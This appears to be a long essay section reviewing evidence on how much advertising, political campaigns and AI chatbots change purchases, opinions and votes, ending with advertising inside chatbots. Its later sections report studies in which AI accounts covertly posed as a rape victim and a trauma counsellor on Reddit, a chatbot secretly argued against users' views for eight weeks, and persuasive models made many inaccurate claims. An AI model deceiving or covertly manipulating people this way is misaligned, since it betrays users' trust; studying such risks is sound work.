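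Advertisers who skip the trial face a worse problem, because the people who see an advertisement may already be more likely to buy. If showing an advertisement costs half a cent and each extra sale brings in $30, the advertisement breaks even by persuading one person in 6,000. If the people who saw it were already one percentage point more likely to buy, that difference would be 60 times the effect needed to break even. Yet in 2008 the president of comScore, a company that measures online audiences, called it "straightforward" to compare buyers who had seen an advertisement with those who hadn't, and reported improvements of 300 per cent.

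### eBay's search advertisements

A trial can show that a very high estimate of advertising's return is wrong, even if it can't measure the return precisely. In 2012 eBay stopped paying for the advertisements that appeared when people searched for its name on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine. About 99.5 per cent of the lost clicks were replaced by clicks on the free links on the same page. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, concluded that these advertisements had no measurable short-term benefit.

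eBay also switched off its other Google search advertisements, for phrases such as "used guitar", in a random 30 per cent or so of American television markets for two months. Sales there hardly fell. The economists put the return on these advertisements at −63 per cent, whereas a conventional analysis of eBay's records had put it above 1,000 per cent. The advertisements did bring in new and occasional customers, but most of the money went on clicks by regular customers, who would have come anyway.

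Few companies are as well known as eBay, and if a company stops advertising on searches for its own name, a rival may buy the space. Andrey Simonov, Chris Nosko and Justin Rao reported in 2018, from experiments on Bing, that these advertisements brought a brand only 1 to 4 per cent more visits when no competitor was advertising. But when competitors advertised and the brand didn't, they took 18 to 42 per cent of its clicks. So some of this spending is defensive, and gives shoppers nothing they wouldn't have found without it.

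### Television advertising for 288 brands

In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) studied 288 established brands of packaged goods. The advertising wasn't randomly assigned, so they looked for variation that was close to random. Companies buy most television advertising months ahead, often in bundles, and later take whatever slots a local station has left. Viewers in Cleveland may therefore see more commercials for a cereal in a given week than viewers in Pittsburgh, for reasons unrelated to local demand for cereal. The researchers compared sales across shops and weeks after removing lasting differences between shops, seasonal patterns and national trends. They got nearly the same results when they instead compared neighbouring counties on either side of a television market's border.

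A new study estimates that doubling advertising would raise the median brand's sales by only about 1 per cent, including later purchases. Two thirds of its 288 estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Earlier reviews of published studies found average effects more than ten times the new median, but those reviews may reflect the usual bias towards publishing positive results. A set of household trials from the 1980s, which researchers almost certainly hadn't selected for positive results, found an average effect about twice as large as the new study's.

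Assuming manufacturers earn a 30 per cent margin, the median brand got back about 12 cents of profit for each dollar it spent in a typical week of advertising. The return on all its advertising was higher, at 43 cents per dollar, because the first commercials raise sales more than the last. About a third of the brands seemed to earn more by advertising than they would have without it, though for most brands the range of uncertainty included both a profit and a loss.

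Shapiro and colleagues suggest that managers may fear for their careers if they reveal that their campaigns lost money, or may believe analyses that credit advertising with sales it didn't cause. The results apply to established brands, and the model measures each commercial's effect for only a year. If people buy a brand of soup because they grew up with its commercials, the study would miss most of that effect.

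### What Facebook's trials found

Online platforms can run controlled trials for free because they control who sees each advertisement. When the advertisement being tested on Facebook wins the auction to be shown to someone in the control group, the software shows that person the runner-up instead.

*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) used 15 such trials to check the methods that advertisers use when they have no control group. In half of the trials, every method's estimate was off by a factor of about three, usually too high. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) repeated the check for two methods, with 663 trials and over 5,000 facts about each user. One method, matching, compares people who saw the advertisement with similar people who didn't. The other uses machine learning to predict who will see the advertisement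 and who will buy, then looks for a link between seeing and buying that the predictions don't explain. The table gives the median lift, meaning the extra actions as a percentage of those that would have happened anyway.

| Action | Randomised trial | Machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
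| Final, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The published version (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) gives slightly different figures, with a median lift of 6 per cent for final actions. Both methods fail because the auction selects viewers using information that changes from moment to moment, most of which Facebook doesn't keep. An advertiser with less data than Facebook has little chance of doing better.

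In the trials, online advertising had statistically significant effects on 1,170 of the 1,673 outcomes measured, and all but ten of those effects were positive. But the companies had chosen to run tests, and the sample included only large campaigns. The effects were also small in absolute terms, with a median increase in final actions of 0.02 percentage points, or one more for every 5,000 people who saw the advertisement. If reaching each person costs 2 cents, each extra purchase costs $100, which might be worthwhile for a bank but not for a biscuit maker.

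Counting clicks can miss much of the effect of online advertising on sales. In 2014 Randall Lewis and David Reiley reported a trial in which a retailer advertised on Yahoo to 1.6 million of its customers. Purchases rose by 5 per cent, and 78 per cent of the increase came from people who never clicked on the advertisements. Almost all of the increase was in physical shops.

### Advertisements matched to personality

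Calo's forecast that companies would learn to find each person's weak points implies that tailored messages should work better than general ones. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested a mild version of this with advertisements for a British beauty retailer. Facebook didn't let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers selected women who had liked pages popular with extraverts, such as "Making People Laugh", or with introverts, such as "Stargate". In each group, they ran some advertisements written for extraverts and some written for introverts.

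The campaign reached 3.1 million women, of whom 390 bought something. There were about 15 purchases per 100,000 women when the advertisement matched the audience and about 10 when it didn't, a rise of 54 per cent. Matching made no difference to clicks. In a second study, people were 31 per cent more likely to install a crossword app when its advertisement matched their openness to new experiences, though nearly all the gain came from people low in openness. In a third study, which advertised a puzzle game to a mostly introverted audience, the installation rate was 0.37 per cent with a soothing advertisement and 0.32 per cent with the company's usual "Ready? FIRE!" version.

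All three studies compare advertisements with one another, and none had a group that saw no advertisement, so nobody knows how many of the 390 women would have bought something anyway. The returns of 219 to 410 per cent that Matz and colleagues report for the beauty campaign include purchases by all 390.

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a more basic objection in 2018. The researchers had chosen the audiences, but Facebook's software chose who within each audience saw each advertisement, and it looks for people likely to respond. *The A-B Test Deception* calls this problem "divergent delivery". Suppose 2 per cent of keen shoppers and 0.2 per cent of other people buy, whether or not they see an advertisement. If the software shows one advertisement to a group that is 80 per cent keen shoppers and another to a group that is 30 per cent, the purchase rates will be 1.64 and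 0.74 per cent. The first advertisement will look more than twice as persuasive, although neither persuaded anyone. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) describes the same flaw in the tools that platforms offer for comparing advertisements.

Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's software was very unlikely to explain their results. They have a point. If the software had generally found better customers for one advertisement, that advertisement would have done better with both audiences. Instead, each advertisement did better with the audience it was written for. Their results also held after they adjusted for age. But the software can choose viewers separately for each combination of advertisement and audience, and the Facebook trials show that even adjusting for thousands of characteristics may not remove the bias. The effect of matching is plausible but unproven.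 A better test would let the software choose each person before a matched, mismatched or unrelated advertisement was picked at random.

### What tracking data is worth

Most targeting relies on what people have done rather than on their personalities. Anna Tuchman and Bradley Shapiro, two of the economists from the television study, worked with Nils Wernerfelt and Robert Moakler to measure how much advertisers on Meta gain from records of purchases on other companies' websites. For a small random share of users, Meta ignored those records and aimed advertisements at people likely to click rather than buy. Across more than 70,000 advertisers, the median cost of gaining an extra customer would rise from about $44 to $60 without the purchase records.

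This is strong evidence that the data helps advertisers, because it counts only customers gained through the advertising. But it doesn't show that the data gives advertisers power over anyone, since they can save money just by not showing tent ads to people who never camp.

In 2019 Google switched off tracking cookies for a random part of the traffic to 500 large publishers, whose advertising income from that traffic fell by 52 per cent on average. The fall shows how much more advertisers will pay for viewers they can track, but the eBay case is a reason not to use advertisers' spending as a measure of what their advertising achieves.

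Eduardo Schnadower Mustri, Idris Adjerid and Alessandro Acquisti compared products from advertisements targeted at their study's participants with similar products from an ordinary search. The advertised products were roughly 10 per cent more expensive and came from poorly rated sellers more often. This counts against the claim that targeting leads people to good deals, though targeting may still introduce them to products they wouldn't have thought to search for.

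### Advertisements written by AI

Language models make it cheap to write a different advertisement for every kind of person. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), participants rated AI-written iPhone advertisements aimed at different personality traits. After reading the version for extraverts, participants said they would pay $33 more for the phone for each standard deviation they scored higher in extraversion. The equivalent figure for openness was $19, which could be due to chance. Nobody had to buy a phone, so the answers may partly reflect how much participants liked the advertisement.

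AI may help advertisers more with general persuasive techniques than with personalisation. In 2025 Elyas Meguellati and colleagues reported that people liked personality-matched advertisements about equally whether a language model or human writers had written them. When both used general techniques such as appeals to authority or popularity, people chose the AI's version about 59 per cent of the time.

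In 2025, Meta's researchers reported a test of AI-written advertisements on real users. They had used reinforcement learning to train a model on the past click rates of advertisements, so that it would write text people were likely to click on. For ten weeks, they randomly assigned about 35,000 advertisers to either this model or an older AI model that only imitated good examples. The new model raised click rates by 6.7 per cent compared with the older one, but this may not mean a similar increase in sales. In the beauty campaign, purchases differed even though clicks did not, and most of the retailer's extra sales on Yahoo came from people who hadn't clicked.

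### What an extra purchase means

Suppose a trial finds that an advertisement caused 20 more purchases per 100,000 people. The advertisement may have told buyers that the product existed, reminded them of something they already liked, given them a new taste for it, or led them to buy now what they would have bought next month. A trial that ends with the campaign can't distinguish these effects, but a longer one can distinguish some of them. The figures below are invented.

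| Explanation | Extra purchases during the campaign | Next two months | Rest of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale moved forward in time | +20 | −20 | 0 |
| Reminder | +20 | 0 | 0 |
| Lasting information or taste | +20 | +10 | +30 |

The television study covers a year, but it wouldn't show the pattern in the first row, because its main model assumes that the effect of a commercial shrinks by a tenth each week and never reverses.

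Advertising can inform people about a product or change their taste for it. In a 2001 study, Daniel Ackerberg separated these effects using records of which households had seen commercials for a new yoghurt and which had bought it. He reasoned that if the commercials mainly told people about the yoghurt, they should have little effect on those who had already tried it, whereas added prestige should affect everyone. The commercials raised purchases among households that were new to the yoghurt and had little effect on the others. eBay's advertisements similarly affected mostly people who seldom used the site.

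An advertisement can increase rivals' sales by reminding people of something they like. Navdeep Sahni ran experiments on a restaurant website and reported in 2016 that advertising one restaurant also sent customers to others serving the same food, at least when people saw the advertisement only a few times. Someone who sees a picture of a curry may remember that she likes curry and then go to her usual restaurant.

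A trial could also give a control group the facts in the advertisement, such as the price and ingredients, in plain text. If people who saw the real advertisement still bought more than the control group a year later, and still chose the product without a reminder, information alone would not explain the difference.

### Information, created wants or wasted money

The yoghurt and eBay results are the best support here for the view that advertising serves people's own wants. But a first purchase only gives people an opportunity to learn whether a product is good, and the price comparison by Mustri and colleagues suggests that targeted advertisements often give them a worse opportunity than a search would.

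Shapiro tested the critics' prediction that advertising makes people buy more in total. He studied antidepressants, again by comparing counties on either side of television borders, and reported in 2018 that commercials for one drug also raised sales of its competitors, so advertising enlarged the whole market. This is not enough to show the dependence effect, because many people with depression go untreated and the commercials may have led some of them to seek treatment. In later work he found that the commercials also reduced the number of days people missed from work. To show that advertisers created a want, critics would need to find that advertising also enlarges the market for something like deodorant, where there is no untreated illness to explain the increase.

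Sceptics are right that many companies overpay for advertising and that conventional measurements of its effect are often badly wrong. But the evidence doesn't support concluding that advertising rarely changes what people buy. The Facebook trials found a positive effect on most outcomes, and many of the television estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest one. None of these studies measured whether advertising changed people's preferences, or the combined effect of a lifetime of advertising.

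Facebook already has part of a better test, a randomly chosen group of users who see no advertisements in their feeds. Since it earned about $16 a month from each American or Canadian user in 2022, advertisers that keep half of each extra dollar of sales needed about $32 of extra sales per user each month to break even. Researchers could compare the bank and shop records of users with and without advertisements to see where that money came from. If users with advertisements spent more on clothes and cosmetics overall, and saved less, critics would have evidence that advertising makes people want to buy more. If they spent the same in total but more of it with advertisers, the advertising would mostly have moved sales from one firm to another. If they spent less than an extra $32 a month with advertisers, the advertisers would have been losing money on Facebook for years.

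## How much campaigns and chatbots change political opinions and votes

Because ballots are secret, a campaign can't look up how someone voted the way a shop can look up whether someone bought its shoes. Researchers therefore measure political persuasion by asking people their opinions, checking public records of who voted, or comparing official results from areas that got different amounts of campaigning. Surveys are the cheapest method but the easiest to misread, because many record what people think a few minutes after hearing an argument, when the vote may be months away.

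### Visits, phone calls and advertisements

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, including nine of their own. In most of them, a campaign or an allied group visited, phoned or wrote to randomly chosen voters, and researchers compared those voters' choice of candidate with that of people the group had not contacted. The best estimate of the average effect in American general elections was zero.

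They found exceptions. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, a group that supported abortion rights surveyed voters to find those who agreed with it, then told them that the incumbent did not share their view. This won votes, but the tactic requires a candidate whose position surprises voters and enough money to find the ones who will object to it.

Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments testing 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 Americans. Some people watched a campaign advertisement and others watched a commercial for car insurance. On average, a campaign advertisement moved ratings of the candidate it was about by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Effects were about equally small for attack and promotional advertisements, and for Democrats and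 Republicans, so the small average doesn't seem to result from large effects cancelling out.

Those people watched one or two advertisements, whereas a real campaign may show someone hundreds. Minali Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) reported a trial of a whole campaign, in which a left-leaning organisation spent $8.9 million on social media advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden during the eight months before the 2020 election. The organisation chose two million voters in five battleground states whom it considered persuadable, and withheld the advertisements from a random subset of them.

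Overall turnout didn't detectably change. It rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, a difference that chance could barely explain. If the two million people had been evenly divided, had all seen the advertisements, and had voted the way they leaned, Biden would have gained 4,000 votes and Trump would have lost 3,000. Each vote added to Biden's margin would have cost about $1,300. The researchers had only turnout records, so they couldn't tell whether anyone had switched sides.

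Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) instead removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users for six weeks before the same election, in a study of about 63,000 people. This had no detectable effect on what people knew, how they rated the candidates, whether they voted or how much they donated. One reason may be that campaigns sent most of their presidential advertisements to their own supporters, often to ask for money. Participants could also still see political advertisements on television, so the result covers only Facebook and Instagram advertisements in the last weeks of a long campaign.

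### Why persuasion is weaker near a general election

Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and in votes on ballot measures. In a general election, the ballot lists each candidate's party, and most voters choose on that basis. By then they have also heard a lot about the candidates, and the other side is sending them messages too. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so a single leaflet may influence a voter who has heard of none of them.

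The effects of campaigning also fade. In some of the 49 experiments, campaigns persuaded people months before a general election, but the effect had usually gone by election day, and the same methods stopped working closer to the vote. During the 2006 race for governor of Texas, Alan Gerber and colleagues randomised when and how heavily Rick Perry's campaign advertised on television in different parts of the state. The advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but most of the effect disappeared within about a week.

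Coppock and colleagues' results fit this explanation less well, because the advertisements they tested had no more effect during the primaries than during the general election. Perhaps people already knew too much about the presidential candidates for one advertisement to matter. In 2022 John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw compared election results with the amount of television advertising from 2000 to 2018. They reported larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential races, which suggests that advertising works best when voters know little about the candidates.

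Changing whether people vote is sometimes easier than changing how they vote. Before a Michigan primary in 2006, Gerber and colleagues sent some households a letter listing which of their neighbours had voted in earlier elections and promising an updated list afterwards. Turnout was 37.8 per cent among people who got the letter and 29.7 per cent among those who got nothing. The letter worked through the threat of embarrassment and gave people no reason to prefer any candidate, so it would be odd to call the extra votes a change in political opinion.

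### What microtargeting adds

If most messages do little on average, a campaign might do better by sending each person the message that suits them. Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. They first showed a large number of Americans randomly chosen advertisements about a policy and measured how each one changed support for it. They then used software to look for patterns in which sorts of people each advertisement persuaded. Finally, they compared three strategies on new participants: showing each person the advertisement the software predicted would work best on them, showing everyone the one that had worked best on average, and picking one at random.

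Matching can help only if different groups respond best to different messages. The numbers below are invented.

| | Message about jobs | Message about families |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on Democrats | +5 points | +2 points |
| Effect on Republicans | +1 point | +3 points |
| Average, if the groups are equal in size | +3 points | +2.5 points |

A campaign that sent everyone its single best message would gain 3 points. If it instead sent the jobs message to Democrats and the families message to Republicans, it would gain 4 points, a third more. But if both groups responded best to the jobs message, matching messages to party would add nothing.

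In Tappin and colleagues' first study, which compared messages about the same policy, matching messages to people beat each of the other strategies by an average of 70 per cent or more. This advantage came mainly from one of the two policies tested. The advantage was smaller in their second study, which used matching to choose which policy to discuss with each person.

Matching on more than one trait didn't improve the results. One likely reason is that small groups make testing unreliable. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, a comparison of two groups of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 2 points. If a campaign divides those people into 20 types, it has only 50 of each type to compare, and the margin rises to about 10 points, far more than any of these messages achieves. A campaign that knows someone's party may therefore already have most of what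 it needs, which weakens the claim that vast personal records give it a hold over each voter. (The European Union now limits the personal data campaigns can use for targeting.)

Experiments with AI have had similar results. Argyle (2025) found little evidence that messages tailored by an AI persuaded people much more than a single generic message. This study and Tappin's both measured opinions in surveys, so neither shows how many votes a campaign would gain from targeting.

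### Cambridge Analytica

The most famous case of microtargeting began in 2014, when Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, paid roughly 270,000 people to take a personality test through a Facebook app. Facebook's rules at the time also let apps collect information about users' friends, such as the pages they had liked, so the app gathered data from as many as 87 million profiles. Kogan passed data on to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy whose clients later included Trump's 2016 campaign.

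The firm said it could use such data to predict the personality of every American adult and write advertisements to match. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, boasted that it held thousands of facts about each of them. After Trump won, both the firm and its critics had reason to believe the ads had worked.

Britain's data protection regulator seized the company's computers and reported in 2020 that its methods were mostly ordinary and used by other firms too. The regulator thought the company might have exaggerated how much data it had, and found that some of its staff had doubted the claims in its advertising. Kogan told American senators that his scores were more likely to be wrong about all five of a person's main traits than right about all five, though by then he had good reason to play them down. The New York Times reported in 2017 that Ted Cruz's presidential campaign had also hired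 the company, found its predictions unreliable and stopped using them.

Nobody ran a trial of Cambridge Analytica's advertisements, so this evidence doesn't rule out that they had an effect. Matz and colleagues' experiments with beauty products suggest that matching advertisements to personality may help a little, but swaying voters in a general election is much harder than selling make-up.

Misusing the quiz data was a serious wrong whether or not the advertisements worked. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Facebook had deceived its users about how well it protected their data, and had misled the public about its investigations of other apps. Schuettler (2026), in *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*, reports that the jury counted more than 43 million violations of state consumer law. The jury left the penalty to the judge, and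 the state had asked for the maximum of $5,000 per violation, or over $215 billion. Meta said it disagreed with the verdict. The jury was deciding whether Facebook had told people the truth, so its verdict isn't evidence that the quiz data changed anyone's vote.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade nearly 77,000 British adults on 707 political issues. People rated how far they agreed with a statement, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes, then rated their agreement again. A conversation moved people's views 41 to 52 per cent further than reading a 200-word message from the same model. About 40 per cent of one model's effect remained a month later.

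The researchers then varied the models to see what made a difference.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn (openly available models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with just telling it to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

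The researchers trained a second model on earlier conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind, and used its predictions to choose the chatbot's replies. With this help, a small model that anyone can download became about as persuasive as one of OpenAI's much larger ones. So a group with little money could build a persuasive chatbot even if the large companies forbade it to use theirs.

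Facts worked better than moral appeals or techniques borrowed from canvassers. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. This fits Mercier's view that people change their minds when given reasons. A defender of political persuasion might expect it to leave voters better informed.

But the models were less accurate when they were told to use more facts. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. In the most persuasive combination of model and method, almost 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded, since telling a model to invent facts made it no more convincing. The errors look more like a side effect of producing so many claims so quickly.

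Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of real candidates. In conversations of about six minutes before the 2024 American election, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one that argued for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* notes that the 3.9-point shift is well above what strategists usually see from video advertisements. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. They also had large effects on people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, where voters had no party label to guide them.

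A Trump supporter who moves 4 points on such a scale, from 10 to 14 out of 100, will still vote for Trump. Only people near the middle are likely to switch, and there aren't many of them by the end of a presidential campaign. A shift of 4 points therefore doesn't mean that 4 per cent of people changed their vote.

### Chatbots against professional persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders who had money at stake. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them, and could win up to £1,000. Nobody told the people being persuaded whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

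| Persuader | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| Champion debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Among people who had opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans.

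The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its usual conversations contained about 37 checkable claims, compared with about 12 in the slowed-down ones. People were poor at noticing false claims, and persuaders who made more inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to be seen as liars. This fits poorly with Mercier's theory that people are good at filtering out bad information.

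The final experiment measured behaviour by letting people give Save the Children any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by less than 7 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to real donations. The canvassers were also typing, so they couldn't rely on a friendly face or people's reluctance to shut the door.

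How much a message changes people's opinions may also be a poor guide to how much it changes their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that chatbots persuaded people to take actions such as signing petitions. But the conversations that changed opinions most weren't reliably the ones that changed behaviour, and giving people many facts was less effective at getting them to act.

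When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, most of the persuasion had worn off. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero. In the donation study, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. By the strict meaning of a preference shift, then, the AI produced a small shift on policy and no detectable shift on giving.

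### Getting people to listen

All these participants were paid to have the conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that a message has to reach someone before she can accept it. As a rough formula:

effect on the electorate = share who take part × effect on them × share of the effect that lasts

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7 per cent of them replied. If each voter who replied had moved by 12.9 points, average opinion among everyone the campaign contacted would have moved by 0.22 points. If the effect had then faded as it did in the follow-up, only 0.03 points would have been left. An advertisement a tenth as persuasive that reached half of the people contacted would have had about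 three times the chatbots' initial effect.

The calculation makes favorable assumptions about the chatbot, because many people who reply to a text message won't stay for a long discussion, and those who do may already agree with the campaign. People may also resent being approached this way. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, found that people in Britain and the United States judged campaign messages more harshly when the messages tried to persuade and when they came from an AI.

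Chen and colleagues estimated that, including the expense of getting people's attention, persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 by conventional means, but that conventional campaigning was much easier to expand. The models they tested were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on more than 19,000 people and found that they beat standard campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. A more persuasive model lowers the cost of each persuaded voter but doesn't get more voters to reply.

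AI can persuade people outside a paid survey when they want an argument. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. According to Linch, the accounts changed more minds than about 98 per cent of human users. One account posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor, so some of their success may have come from false authority that an honest chatbot wouldn't have.

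### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience, because users come to it with questions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what would happen if such a chatbot covertly tried to persuade its users. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

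Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that surveys probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to listen to an argument.

The experiment is the best evidence so far on this question, but the comparison between 1 point and 21 needs care. If the effect of the open conversation faded at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues found, only about 0.05 SD would remain after ten months. The covert effect might fade too, but a company could keep its chatbot slanted for years. People who seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot would also have heard very little of the hidden argument, though a chatbot could raise the subject itself instead of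 waiting for users to do so.

By the formula above, a chatbot that moved all its users by 1 point would have a larger effect than a text-message campaign that moved 1.7 per cent of voters by 21 points, an average of 0.36 points per voter. A slant built into a service that people use every day may matter more than a persuasive argument that few of them hear, as the experiment on X's feed also suggests. But this holds only if the slant always pushes in the same direction. In the chatbot experiment, the bot argued against whatever each person believed, so its effects would partly have cancelled out across the group.

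### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns in the November 2026 midterms mostly used AI to make ordinary advertisements. *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) had identified 164 of these by early September. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that spending on promoting such advertisements had reached $187 million by November, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections. Groups affiliated with the Republicans were behind 90 per cent of the advertisements. Some used AI only to replace stock footage, while others showed an opponent saying invented words. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that over 70 per cent of the videos didn't disclose that they contained AI.

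The $187 million mostly paid for showing the advertisements, and campaigns would have spent much of it on conventional ones if AI hadn't existed. The amount spent doesn't measure how many people changed their minds. A sensible campaign would use AI to produce advertisements more cheaply even if they were no more persuasive.

The election result doesn't measure this either. Tadepalli argues that if AI advertising worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. However, a party that expects to lose may advertise more, and might have lost by more without the advertisements. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons unrelated to advertising. The result is fair evidence against an enormous effect but almost no evidence against a small one. To find out what AI added, a campaign would have to show an AI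 advertisement in some randomly chosen television markets and a conventional one with the same message in others.

### A trial that would measure votes

The chatbot experiments measure how opinions change among people who agree to talk. The effect on an election also depends on who agrees, what the other side tells them afterwards, and whether they remember any of the conversation when they vote. A trial could cover all of this by offering the conversation to people chosen at random, then comparing everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't. The comparison would include people who ignored the offer, as an election does.

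Because ballots are secret, the researchers would have to randomise whole precincts, the small areas that report their results separately. A campaign would invite voters to chat with its AI in some precincts, send the same number of ordinary text messages in others, and do nothing in the rest. If the opposing campaign also took part, the researchers could compare precincts where one side used a chatbot with precincts where both did, to see whether the effects cancelled out. They could survey some voters a week and a year later, without mentioning the campaign, to find out whether opinions had changed as well as votes.

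An experiment comparing votes between two groups of precincts would have to be very large. If precinct results typically differ by 3 percentage points from what past elections would predict, an experiment with 2,000 precincts in each group would have a margin of error of about 0.19 points. That could detect the 1-point effect that covert persuasion achieved, but a text-message campaign with a reply rate of 1.7 per cent would probably have too small an effect to detect.

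## Chatbots that sell products or prolong conversations

A campaign has to get voters to talk to its chatbot, but many shoppers already ask chatbots what to buy. A search page separates paid results from the rest, even if many people overlook the labels. A chatbot asked about mattresses can choose which three to mention, praise one of them and answer the shopper's doubts about it in the same conversation. Mercier argues that people resist advertisements partly because they know the advertiser wants their money. A shopper who thinks the chatbot's advice is neutral doesn't have that reason to be wary.

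### Advertisements and shopping agents in 2026

In February, OpenAI (2026) began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns there, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, and over 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week. The company promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that advertisements would be separate from answers and wouldn't influence them. It also said advertisers wouldn't see conversations and that it doesn't optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT.

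ChatGPT uses one system to write answers and another to pick advertisements, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The second system turns the conversation into search queries and lists of numbers to find matching advertisements, and a language model interprets the conversation to suggest others. So the conversation affects which advertisements appear, but they shouldn't affect the answer. Outsiders could check this by asking ChatGPT the same thousand product questions before and after a brand starts advertising. If it recommended that brand more often afterward, but not similar brands that hadn't advertised, the separation would have failed.

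In September OpenAI also began testing Sponsored Agents, which it describes in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Someone who clicks on an advertisement can chat with an agent sponsored by the advertiser. The conversation is also an advertisement, though the user chose to start it and can see who is paying.

In May 2026, *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* reported that Google could show advertisements above, below and, in some countries, inside its AI summaries of search results, while Anthropic said its Claude assistant would carry none. Since December 2025, Meta has used what people tell its AI assistant to choose which advertisements to show them elsewhere, though not at first in the European Union, Britain or South Korea (MacRumors, 2025). Meta says it excludes topics such as health, religion and politics, but 9to5Mac notes that the only way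 to opt out is to stop using Meta's AI products.

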